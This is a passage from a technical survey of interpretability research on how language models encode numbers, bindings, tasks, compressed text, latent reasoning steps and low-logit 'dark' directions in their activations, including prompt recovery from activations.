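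In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition rather than by rotating its calendar circles. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers patched the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". A patch in the other direction produced "14". Even for questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the error in those cases came in converting the sum back to a month.

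The addition takes place around layer 18, on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12. In that layer's MLP, 28 neurons (0.2% of the total) perform most of the addition. Setting their activations to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The calendar circle stores the month in the question and, a few layers later, the month in the answer, but it has no evident role in the addition. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

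### A curve for counting characters

Sometimes a model needs a number that appears nowhere in its input. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Counting the space before the next word, "tin" would fit by bringing the line to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

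The researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form one winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe on an early layer predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the count lies along a single direction.

Ablating the subspace that contains the curve made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers replaced the average for 42, within the six dimensions, with the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line.

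The model uses attention to compare the count with the line width. An attention head applies one matrix to the current position's vector and another to an earlier position's, then scores the pair by the dot product of the results. The current position's vector encodes the count, and the previous line break's vector encodes the width. The matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width. The score therefore peaks when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. If count and width each lay along a single direction, the score would depend on their product, which grows with both and has no peak near the limit. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

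Near the output, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* adds evidence from a small transformer trained on the same kind of task. Ablating the count subspace did not hurt the model's performance early in training, but it did increasing damage as the curve formed.

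### One curve or several directions?

Gurnee and colleagues also describe the count in terms of ten ordinary features. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and two are usually active at once. Adding their directions in the right strengths reproduces the curve with slight kinks. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features (2026)* argues more generally that circles and curves can arise from one-direction features that tend to be active together. Plotting only the strengths of a few chosen features for dates or colours, without their directions, still produces the familiar shapes. However, the features were picked by exploratory inspection, so the plots show that this explanation is possible but not that it is generally right.

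If a curve encodes a continuous quantity, ordinary text should produce activations between the known points, and the model should treat them as intermediate values. Neither has to happen if the curve only connects separate states. Engels and colleagues saw some sign of continuity in 2024, when the phrase "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues reported that distances along an activation curve match distances between the resulting output distributions.

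Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the weekday circle directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that it behaves more like seven separate states:

- The time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts.
- Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.
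- When a prompt was unsure between two days, the activation mostly moved towards the centre from one of them, rather than along the arc between them.

They also explain why Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes. Steering close to the output changes the logits smoothly, but steering at layer 2 changes them in steps, so they change little near each day and rapidly between days. Weekdays are a discrete concept, so other curves may behave differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that outputs change smoothly along curves for colour and temperature.

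How later layers use the shape is also evidence. The line-breaking heads apply a single rotation that works for every width, and this depends on the angles between the feature directions. An account based only on which features are active together doesn't explain those angles. A researcher could fit such a rotation on some values and test it on others. If both descriptions passed every test of this kind, researchers could use whichever was more convenient.

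Many newly reported shapes still need such tests. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) decoded a map of the night sky from models with about 100 billion parameters, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. This does not show that the models use the map.

### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Circles and curves stay within fixed subspaces, so someone decoding them can learn where to look. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a code that lacks this property. A recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, keeps one vector and updates it with every token. The researchers trained such networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest ones stored all the tokens in the same directions, but at a different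 scale for each position.

Decimal notation works in a similar way. The single number 3.72 holds the digits 3, 7 and 2, and adding $0.1 \times (4 - 7)$ changes the middle digit to 4, giving 3.42. The middle digit has no direction of its own, since there is only one dimension. To read the middle digit, one must first subtract the 3.

Csordás and colleagues edited the networks' vectors in the same way. They subtracted a learned vector for the old token and added one for the new token, scaling both for the position. They compared this edit with swapping a separate linear subspace for each position. The table shows how often each edit produced the intended sequence.

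| Dimensions of the network | Separate subspaces | Scaled edit |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

In the networks with 128 and 256 dimensions, subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked better than subspaces for single tokens, with success rates of 54% and 97%. The researchers found no linear code in the two smallest networks, so a linear reader would have missed a sequence that the network could repeat almost perfectly. This shows that training can produce a magnitude code, but the networks were tiny and the task artificial, so the result is weak evidence of how common such codes are in large language models.

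### Binding: who has the key

A network needs some record of how the concepts in a text are paired, which researchers call binding. "Alice has the key and Bob has the map" contains the same four concepts as "Alice has the map and Bob has the key", so a plain sum of four concept directions would be identical for both sentences.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models add matching markers to the activations at the two words of a pair:

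$$h_{\text{Alice}} \approx f_{\text{Alice}} + p_1, \qquad h_{\text{key}} \approx f_{\text{key}} + q_1,$$

with $p_2$ and $q_2$ for Bob and the map. The vectors $p_1$ and $q_1$ can differ, as long as the model treats them as a match. To find what Alice has, the model looks for the item whose marker matches hers. The researchers estimated differences between markers by averaging over many contexts and used them to intervene on the bindings. Randomly chosen vectors didn't work as markers, but points between valid markers often did. Markers that lay close together were hard for the model to distinguish. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models (2024)* connects binding to order: a small subspace records whether an item came first, second or third, and interventions there affect the binding.

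A later account, *Mixing Mechanisms (2025)*, distinguishes three ways to look up the answer to "What does Bob have?". A positional lookup retrieves the item from the second pair, a lexical one retrieves it from the pair that contains "Bob", and a reflexive one uses a pointer to the word "map". All three give the same answer here, but their answers differ if a researcher patches the lookup signal into a run on "Bob has the coin, Carol has the pen, and Dan has the map". The positional lookup then retrieves the pen, the lexical one the coin, and the reflexive one the map. If the new text didn't mention a map, the reflexive lookup would fail.

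These differences affect what decoding can find. If the model relies on position, the activation at the end of the question may at first contain only "the second pair". Searching that activation for "map" would then find nothing, even though the model already has the information it needs to produce that answer.

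## How phrases, passages and tasks are packed into one vector

Besides binding concepts at different words, a model has to assemble single concepts whose names span several tokens. Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, receives "northeastern" as the four tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which identifies the word. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model first has access to the whole word at the last token.

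*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports a sign that the model assembles a multi-token word at the word's last token. The researchers trained probes to identify the token at a position, and the tokens just before it, from the activation at that position. The probes' accuracy fell within the early layers at the last token of names such as "Eiffel Tower", and at the last token of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. The researchers hypothesize that early layers replace the pieces with a representation of the whole, as if the model had a larger vocabulary than its tokenizer. They turned the drop into an "erasure score" and used it to list a model's implicit vocabulary.

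"Erasure" here means that the probes can no longer decode the individual tokens. The activation may still hold them in another form, and later positions can still attend to the earlier tokens. The drop in probe accuracy does not show what has replaced them, but it does suggest that a name's last token is the place to look for its meaning.

### A task condensed from examples

Language models can often work out a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a capable model continues with "Lima". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, argued that the model condenses the set of examples $S$ into one vector $\theta(S)$, the task vector, and then applies it to the query $x$:

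$$\text{output} = f(x;\, \theta(S)).$$

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) spells out how to extract such a vector, using tasks such as copying the first of two items, as in "27@64=27":

1. Write 100 prompts, each with 60 solved examples and one unsolved query. Save the activation at the final "=" in every layer.
2. Combine the saved activations into one vector per layer.
3. Give the model a new query with no examples, patch the vector in at the "=" in the same layer, and check the answer. Repeat this for 100 queries.
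4. Keep the vector from the layer with the highest accuracy.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if the model's accuracy with the vector is close to its accuracy with the examples and higher than its accuracy without them. The vector comes from prompts with other queries, so it cannot simply contain the answer.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar information to a small number of attention heads. A function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on prompts that demonstrate the task:

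$$v = \sum_{(\ell,\,j)\,\in\,A} \bar{a}_{\ell j},$$

where $A$ is the set of heads with the largest causal effect and $\bar{a}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. Adding $v$ to the activation at the end of a prompt triggers the task without any examples, even in ordinary prose that looks nothing like the original prompts. To some extent, the sum of two function vectors triggers a combined task.

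A vector for the task "name the capital" only has to select which of the model's abilities to apply, because the weights already encode the capitals. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often carry information about the possible outputs, such as city names for this task, but that this information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector. A decoder that listed only the likely outputs would therefore miss part of what the vector does.

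*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that both kinds of vector tend to work only when extracted at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. Someone who read the activation a token earlier might conclude that the model had not recognized the task. In the same experiments, function vectors failed to make Google's Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector forms as a linear combination of the examples, but describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

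### Prompts trained into a few vectors

Task vectors appear without training aimed at producing them. Mu and colleagues instead trained a model to condense its prompts into a few extra positions, called gist tokens. During fine-tuning, a mask stops positions after the gist tokens from attending to the original prompt, so information from the prompt can reach them only through the gist tokens. Each gist token has an activation in every layer, so even a single one is a stack of vectors.

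*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and related methods. Gist tokens shortened prompts by a factor of up to 26 with only a minor loss in performance. Another system reached a factor of 480, but its output was much worse. Both were judged by how well the model still did its task, and a model can follow an instruction without being able to reproduce its wording. When the compressed vectors had to reproduce the text exactly, the best methods reached a factor of about 10.

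### One vector, 1,568 tokens

The limit of 10 could come from the vectors themselves or from the encoders that produce them. Kuratov and colleagues removed the encoder and searched for the best vector directly. They froze a language model's weights, placed a random vector $m$ before a text $t_1, \dots, t_N$, and adjusted the entries of $m$ by gradient descent to minimize

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid m,\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

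This measures how improbable the text is under the model when $m$ comes first. The search started afresh for each text and took up to 5,000 steps, which meant 10 to 20 minutes for a long text on a powerful graphics processor. *Memory Tokens* (2025), which uses the same procedure, describes it as overfitting an embedding to one sequence.

The table gives the longest book passages and random word sequences that met the researchers' standard of 99% of tokens correct. Information gain is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's total cross-entropy on the text.

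| Model | Tokens, books | Tokens, random words | Information gain, books | Information gain, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 bits | 501 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 bits | 2,265 bits |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 bits | 3,383 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 bits | 4,541 bits |

In the largest model, a vector can hold only half as many tokens of random words as of prose, but the information gain is nearly the same. Each model seems to have a fixed capacity in bits per vector. The model can predict much of a novel without the vector, so the same capacity covers more tokens of prose than of random words. If a text's total cross-entropy under the model is below that capacity, the vector can remove nearly all of it. Fan fiction published after October 2024 also reached 1,568 tokens, so memorized books don't explain the result.

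The compression factor of 1,568 means that one vector replaces 1,568 ordinary input embeddings, but saving that vector takes more disk space than saving the text. Its 4,096 entries of 16 bits each take up 8,192 bytes, and Kuratov and colleagues put the text at about 0.8 times that size, or roughly 6,550 bytes. The common compression program zlib shrinks book passages by a factor of 2.28, which would bring this one to about 2,900 bytes. A classic compression method that uses the predictions of Pythia-160M, the smallest model in the table, would get it below 1,000. The factor of 1,568 is so high because ordinary embeddings are very wasteful, with each using 8,192 bytes to identify a single token. Even the crammed vector has an information gain of only about 7% of its 65,536 bits.

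The reproduction is also not quite exact. Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy by teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens at every step, even where its own prediction was wrong. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model continue from its own output. At 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.96% of tokens right with teacher forcing but only about 40% on average without it. In their tests, the remaining errors were mostly at the first or second token, and after a wrong start the model failed to reproduce the rest of the text.

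They fixed this by lengthening the text one token at a time. Each search started from the previous vector, and they added the next token only when every token so far was correct. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error in free generation. Restricting the search to 256 dimensions, chosen separately for each text, raised the average to 1,697. So the original figure was about right, though many of the original vectors would have failed in use.

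### What the crammed vector does to the model

The vector does not seem to hold the passage in the form the model normally uses to represent text, since placing it before the same passage makes the model perform much worse. When Tarasov and colleagues did this on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most likely of four continuations, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62% to 41%. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark where the model had to generate its answers, it produced no valid answers, while a random vector in the same place barely hurt performance.

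The researchers then blocked attention to the vector in selected layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal HellaSwag accuracy but destroyed the reconstruction. Blocking it only in the late layers, where the vector attracted the most attention, changed little. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector reproduces text by "brittle steering". The HellaSwag result supports "brittle", since the vector clearly disrupts normal processing. It is weaker evidence about whether the model could answer questions from the vector alone, because the model could also read the passage itself.

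When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search for the same text from different random starts, the resulting vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Every straight path they examined between two of these solutions passed through vectors that gave errors. A decoder that relied on similar contents having similar vectors would fail here.

The number of tokens that can be recovered from a vector depends on the model reading it as well as on the vector itself. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, down to its first few layers, briefly retrained what was left, and repeated the search. With vectors of the same size, one layer could recover 119 tokens, eight layers 625, and the full model 774. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) shows that a frozen model can also produce many correct tokens in a single pass, without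 reading its own output.

Some vectors can therefore make a model output more than a thousand chosen tokens, so an activation's size is no reason to assume it couldn't hold a long passage. This is much weaker evidence about the activations that arise when a model reads ordinary text. The search had a target text and could adjust every entry of the vector over thousands of attempts, whereas an ordinary activation comes from a single pass through layers trained mainly for prediction. The search also took place at the input, before the first layer, while most decoding methods read later layers. Separate experiments are needed to measure how much of a prompt one can recover from ordinary activations.

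### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Many language models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Between steps, they feed back only the tokens they chose, not the much richer vectors behind them. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed that bottleneck. Their method, Coconut, takes the vector from the last layer and uses it directly as the next input embedding, without picking a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a general form for such models:

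$$h_t = F(x,\, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t),$$

where $x$ is the question, $F$ is the transformer and $h_t$ is its last vector. In Coconut, $g$ leaves the vector unchanged. In CODI, a later method, $g$ is a small learned network. After a fixed number of these latent steps, the model returns to words and gives its answer.

Hao and colleagues started with written chains of thought and replaced the steps with vectors in stages, beginning with the first step. They computed the training loss only on the remaining text, so training rewarded vectors for helping the model predict that text, whether or not they summarized the steps they replaced.

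Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. In a small example, Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The model must determine whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A model reasoning in words has to choose whether to follow "wug" or "zug" before it knows which leads to an answer. Hao and colleagues proposed that a vector can represent both options, so the model explores all branches at once, as in breadth-first search.

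Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that this is possible in principle. In their construction, the vector after $c$ steps is an equal mixture of everything the model can reach within $c$ steps:

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v,$$

where $V_c$ is the set of reachable items and $u_v$ is the embedding of item $v$. For Rex, the mixture grows as follows:

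| Step | Items in the vector | Dot product with "blicket" | Dot product with "gorple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rex | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Rex, dax | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Rex, dax, wug, zug | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Rex, dax, wug, zug, blicket | 0.45 | 0 |

A two-layer transformer can do this in $D$ steps, where $D$ is the longest distance between two items in the network of statements. When a transformer of fixed depth reasons in writing, the best known method takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ items, but nobody has shown that this many are necessary. Zhu and colleagues call the mixture a superposition. Unlike the superposition of features described earlier, it has no interference, because their proof gives every item a direction perpendicular to all the others. They also trained small transformers on such problems and reported that the mixtures emerged without any training signal for them.

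### How much of the parallel search holds up

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models search this way. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models with Coconut on ProsQA, then removed the latent vectors to see whether the answers got worse. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, and for GPT-2 it stayed at 99%. When they projected the latent vectors onto the vocabulary, the final answer was already dominant at the first step. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next item was dominant first, and the answer became dominant only at the end. The Coconut models apparently found the answer while reading the question and then kept it through the latent steps.

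Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, reached a similar result for both Coconut and CODI. In their replication with GPT-2, Coconut solved 98% of ProsQA puzzles, against 74% for written reasoning, but this gap may not come from the vectors, because Coconut's training had also exposed it to worked solutions. When they trained single models on the same data to answer in three ways (directly, after written reasoning, or after latent steps), the latent steps brought almost no gain over answering directly. These models might still search several branches while reading the question, but such a search wouldn't depend on the latent vectors.

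Small models trained from scratch behave differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a two-layer model on a simplified version of ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary. It solved 94.5% of the puzzles with its latent vectors and 13.8% without them. Its intermediate vectors favoured the correct next item but left considerable probability on the other branches, as the search account predicts. Unlike in the original Coconut training, the researchers taught these models to name the item at step $i$ after $i$ latent vectors. A model without latent vectors may therefore answer for too early a step, which could explain part of the drop.

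A proof and experiments with small transformers trained on artificial puzzles support the idea of parallel search in one vector. But results from pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut are evidence against it, even on the puzzles that Hao and colleagues designed to require search. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining is the cause, because it trains a model to settle on a single next token. They fed equal mixtures of several token embeddings to Pythia-1B and found that its final layers increasingly favoured a few tokens as pretraining went on.

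### Decoding the latent steps

Latent vectors do matter for arithmetic, and researchers have had some success in reading them for such tasks. One of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's problems is to work out how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. The steps should give 30, 40 and 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected each latent vector onto the vocabulary, kept the ten highest-ranked tokens, and found all three results in the right order.

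Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete expected solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems across the models they tested, when they allowed numbers from the question as inputs to a step. The rate was 24% to 36% for incorrectly answered problems, and solutions borrowed from other problems turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases. They note that this evidence is correlational. They also changed a number in the question to see whether the decoded result changed to match. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could assemble a complete chain of steps that passed all three such checks in 67% of correctly answered problems. This ties the decoded numbers to the question, but doesn't prove that the model uses them to reach its answer. Both methods also learned from written solutions, so vectors from a model that never saw any might be harder to read.

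Researchers can test whether a model uses the content of a latent vector by replacing it with a vector from a different problem. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) explains how to interpret this test for models that answer questions about molecules. If the vectors carry reasoning about a particular molecule, swapping in vectors from another molecule should lower accuracy or shift the answer towards that other molecule. If any vector of the same general kind works equally well, the vectors act more like a fixed prompt that puts the model into a useful mode.

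*CALR* (2026) reports the second outcome for a model whose latent steps come from images of written reasoning. Deleting the latent vectors hurt performance, so the model depended on them. But vectors from different problems were interchangeable, and the researchers could not decode a chain of thought from them. In a related model that used discrete codes instead of continuous vectors, accuracy stayed near 53% even when they deleted or randomized the codes, because that model answered directly from the question without using them.

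## What is lost between the input, the activation and the output

A language model turns a prompt into activations, the final activation into logits, and the logits into a token. Information could be lost at any of these steps. For the first step, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in exact arithmetic, different prompts give different activations, apart from exceptions that have probability zero. This holds even though attention averages the contents of many positions and normalization discards the length of a vector.

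### Why different prompts give different activations

A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The theorem concerns $r(s;\theta)$, the final activation at the last position of a prompt $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. If the initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the map from prompts to these activations is injective with probability one, and it stays injective after any finite number of training steps.

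The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights:

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

With smooth activation functions, every operation in a transformer is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near any point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, in the way that a curve takes up no area in a plane. The difference between two prompts' activations is an analytic function of the weights, so if one setting of the weights separates the prompts, almost all settings do. Such a setting is easy to construct by having one attention head attend almost exclusively to the first token where the prompts differ and copy its identity to the last position. Because the vocabulary and maximum length are finite, there are finitely many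 pairs of prompts, and almost all settings separate every pair. Training can't undo this, because gradient steps don't flatten a region of weight space that has volume into a set that has none.

Real models store rounded numbers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 4,096 entries in its final activation. At 16 bits per entry, there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible activations. There are more possible prompts than that once the length exceeds about 3,860 tokens, so some long prompts must share a final activation. Almost all prompts of that length are gibberish, though, so this need not affect real text.

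Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code and compared all pairs, about 5 billion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest activations were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. None of the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model, collided.

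### Recovering the prompt

If each prompt has its own activation, one can in principle work backwards. The algorithm SIPIT, from the same paper, does this when it has the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. It relies on the fact that an activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position:

1. Run the model on candidate first tokens and compare each resulting activation with the observed one. Keep the token that matches.
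2. Append candidates for the second token to the first, and compare again at the second position.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

For $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, this takes at most $T \times |V|$ trials. SIPIT uses gradients to try promising candidates first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts in 28 seconds on average, compared with 65 minutes when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts tested on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Recovery still works when errors in the activations are less than half the distance between the closest candidates.

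Anyone who stores a prompt's activations is therefore in effect storing the prompt, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules should treat the two alike. Recovering a prompt from the last activation alone is harder. The theorem implies that only one prompt fits, but with 128,000 choices at each position, nobody could try every possible prompt, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

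### Invertible does not mean legible

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails to find something, "it is not because the information is missing". This is true of any property that the prompt determines, but SIPIT doesn't show how to interpret the activation. It only checks whether the activation equals the one that a guess produces, and it would work just as well if someone scrambled all the vectors with a secret code, including those from the guesses. It recovers the prompt, which a researcher studying a model usually has already, but doesn't reveal whether the model represented the prompt as a test or which answer it was most likely to give.

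The theorem is about mutual information, which injectivity keeps at its maximum. Usable information, which depends on what a given reader can extract, can still fall to almost nothing. The erasure effect described earlier is probably an example, since the theorem implies that the activation still determines the tokens that the probes can no longer recover. Two activations that differ by only 0.001 are also distinct vectors, but later layers need not respond to the difference.

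### Directions that barely reach the logits

The next step is the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token and one column per dimension of the residual stream. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, shows how strongly each direction of the stream affects the logits. It splits the matrix's effect on an activation $h$ into separate channels:

$$W_U h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i \,(v_i \cdot h)\, u_i.$$

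The $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the stream, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular patterns of logits, all of length one. The channel multiplies the component of $h$ along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and adds that much of the pattern $u_i$ to the logits. If $\sigma_i$ is close to zero, even a large component along $v_i$ leaves the logits almost unchanged.

A stream with two dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens is enough to illustrate this:

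$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 30 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_U h = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 1.41 and 0.01. The second entry of $h$ is 15 times as large as the first but adds only 0.3 to a single logit.

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the directions with the smallest singular values in Meta's Llama 2 models. Cancedda defined the dark space as the last 5% of directions, or 205 of the 4,096 in the stream, and had suspected that models might use it to carry signals over long stretches of text without disturbing the next prediction.

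Cancedda concluded from the experiments that the dark space serves mainly to make attention sinks possible. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing to fetch must still attend to some token. Many heads attend to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early MLP writes a very large vector at that token, almost entirely in the dark space, so heads can attend to it without much effect on predictions. When Cancedda removed dark components from the stream, predictions became much worse and the model tended to repeat itself. Swapping them between texts, which left the first token unchanged, did no comparable damage.

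*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a second use for the dark space. Some neurons in the final layer have large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small they write almost exclusively into about a dozen of the 768 directions, where the singular values are close to zero. They act through the normalization step just before the unembedding, which rescales every activation to a standard size. Suppose the part of an activation outside the dark space has length 3. If a neuron adds a dark component of length 4, the total length becomes 5, and rescaling leaves the rest only 0.6 times as large as it would be without the neuron. A gap of 4 between the top two logits then shrinks to 2.4, while the ranking of the tokens stays the same. With only two candidate tokens, this lowers the probability of the more likely one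 from 98% to 92%.

To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues ablated the neurons while holding the rescaling factor fixed, which removed much of the neurons' effect on the loss. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues later used a sparse autoencoder to find directions of the same kind in Google's Gemma 2 2B (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). Ablating some of these directions changed how spread out the model's predictions were, but ablating others hardly did, so those may have another function.

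### Swapping dark components

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues returned to Cancedda's original idea in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026). They left the first token untouched throughout, which kept the attention sink intact, and tested tasks that require the model to retrieve information from its context.

In the simplest task, the model read 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again. Models normally predict the second half almost perfectly by copying from the first. The researchers replaced the dark components in four consecutive layers with those from another sequence at the same positions. This brought copying accuracy close to zero in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for many choices of the four layers, while accuracy fell less in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

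They then used NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages that contradict well-known facts. A model that relies on the passage should assign a higher probability to the passage's answer than to the alternative. The researchers shuffled the dark components among the positions of each text, in layers 20 to 23, and rescaled each activation to its original length. As a control, they shuffled components in directions with middling singular values, using enough of these to damage predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text by the same amount. The table gives the share of questions on which the model gave the higher probability to the passage's answer (first two rows) or, for yes/no questions without a passage, to the true answer (last three rows).

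| Test | Qwen3-8B, unchanged | Qwen3-8B, control | Qwen3-8B, dark | Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | Llama-3.1-8B, control | Llama-3.1-8B, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrities | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

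In Qwen3-8B, shuffling the dark components ruins the use of the passage but spares stored facts, while the control does roughly the reverse. The pattern is much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. After the shuffle, Qwen3-8B favors the passage's answer only 22% of the time. On NQ-Swap, the stored answer and an unrelated but plausible answer became more likely by almost the same amount. The models apparently lost access to the passage and shifted toward plausible answers in general, rather than toward their stored knowledge.

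Scaling up the dark components made both models follow the passage more often, although Llama-3.1-8B got worse again when the change was large. Scaling them down made the models follow it less. Kuleshova and colleagues also used the dark share of an activation's length to measure how much a model relies on its context. Combined with a measure of stored knowledge, it was modestly successful at detecting answers and summaries that were unfaithful to their source, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.77. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfaithful text above a random faithful one, and 0.5 is chance.

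These results need not contradict Cancedda's. In both studies, a swap that leaves the first token unchanged has little effect on the average loss on ordinary text, because most words there don't depend on looking up a fact. However, the figures in the table come from only one window of four layers. In earlier layers the control also reduced the use of the passage, and in Llama-3.1-8B it sometimes did so by more than the dark intervention. Shuffling shows that it matters which dark component is at which position, but it doesn't show what the components encode.

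### How a dark component can change later words

The unembedding reads only the final activation. Everything before that passes through other matrices, which may respond strongly to directions that the unembedding barely registers. When an attention head at position $t$ decides how much to attend to an earlier position $s$, for example, it computes

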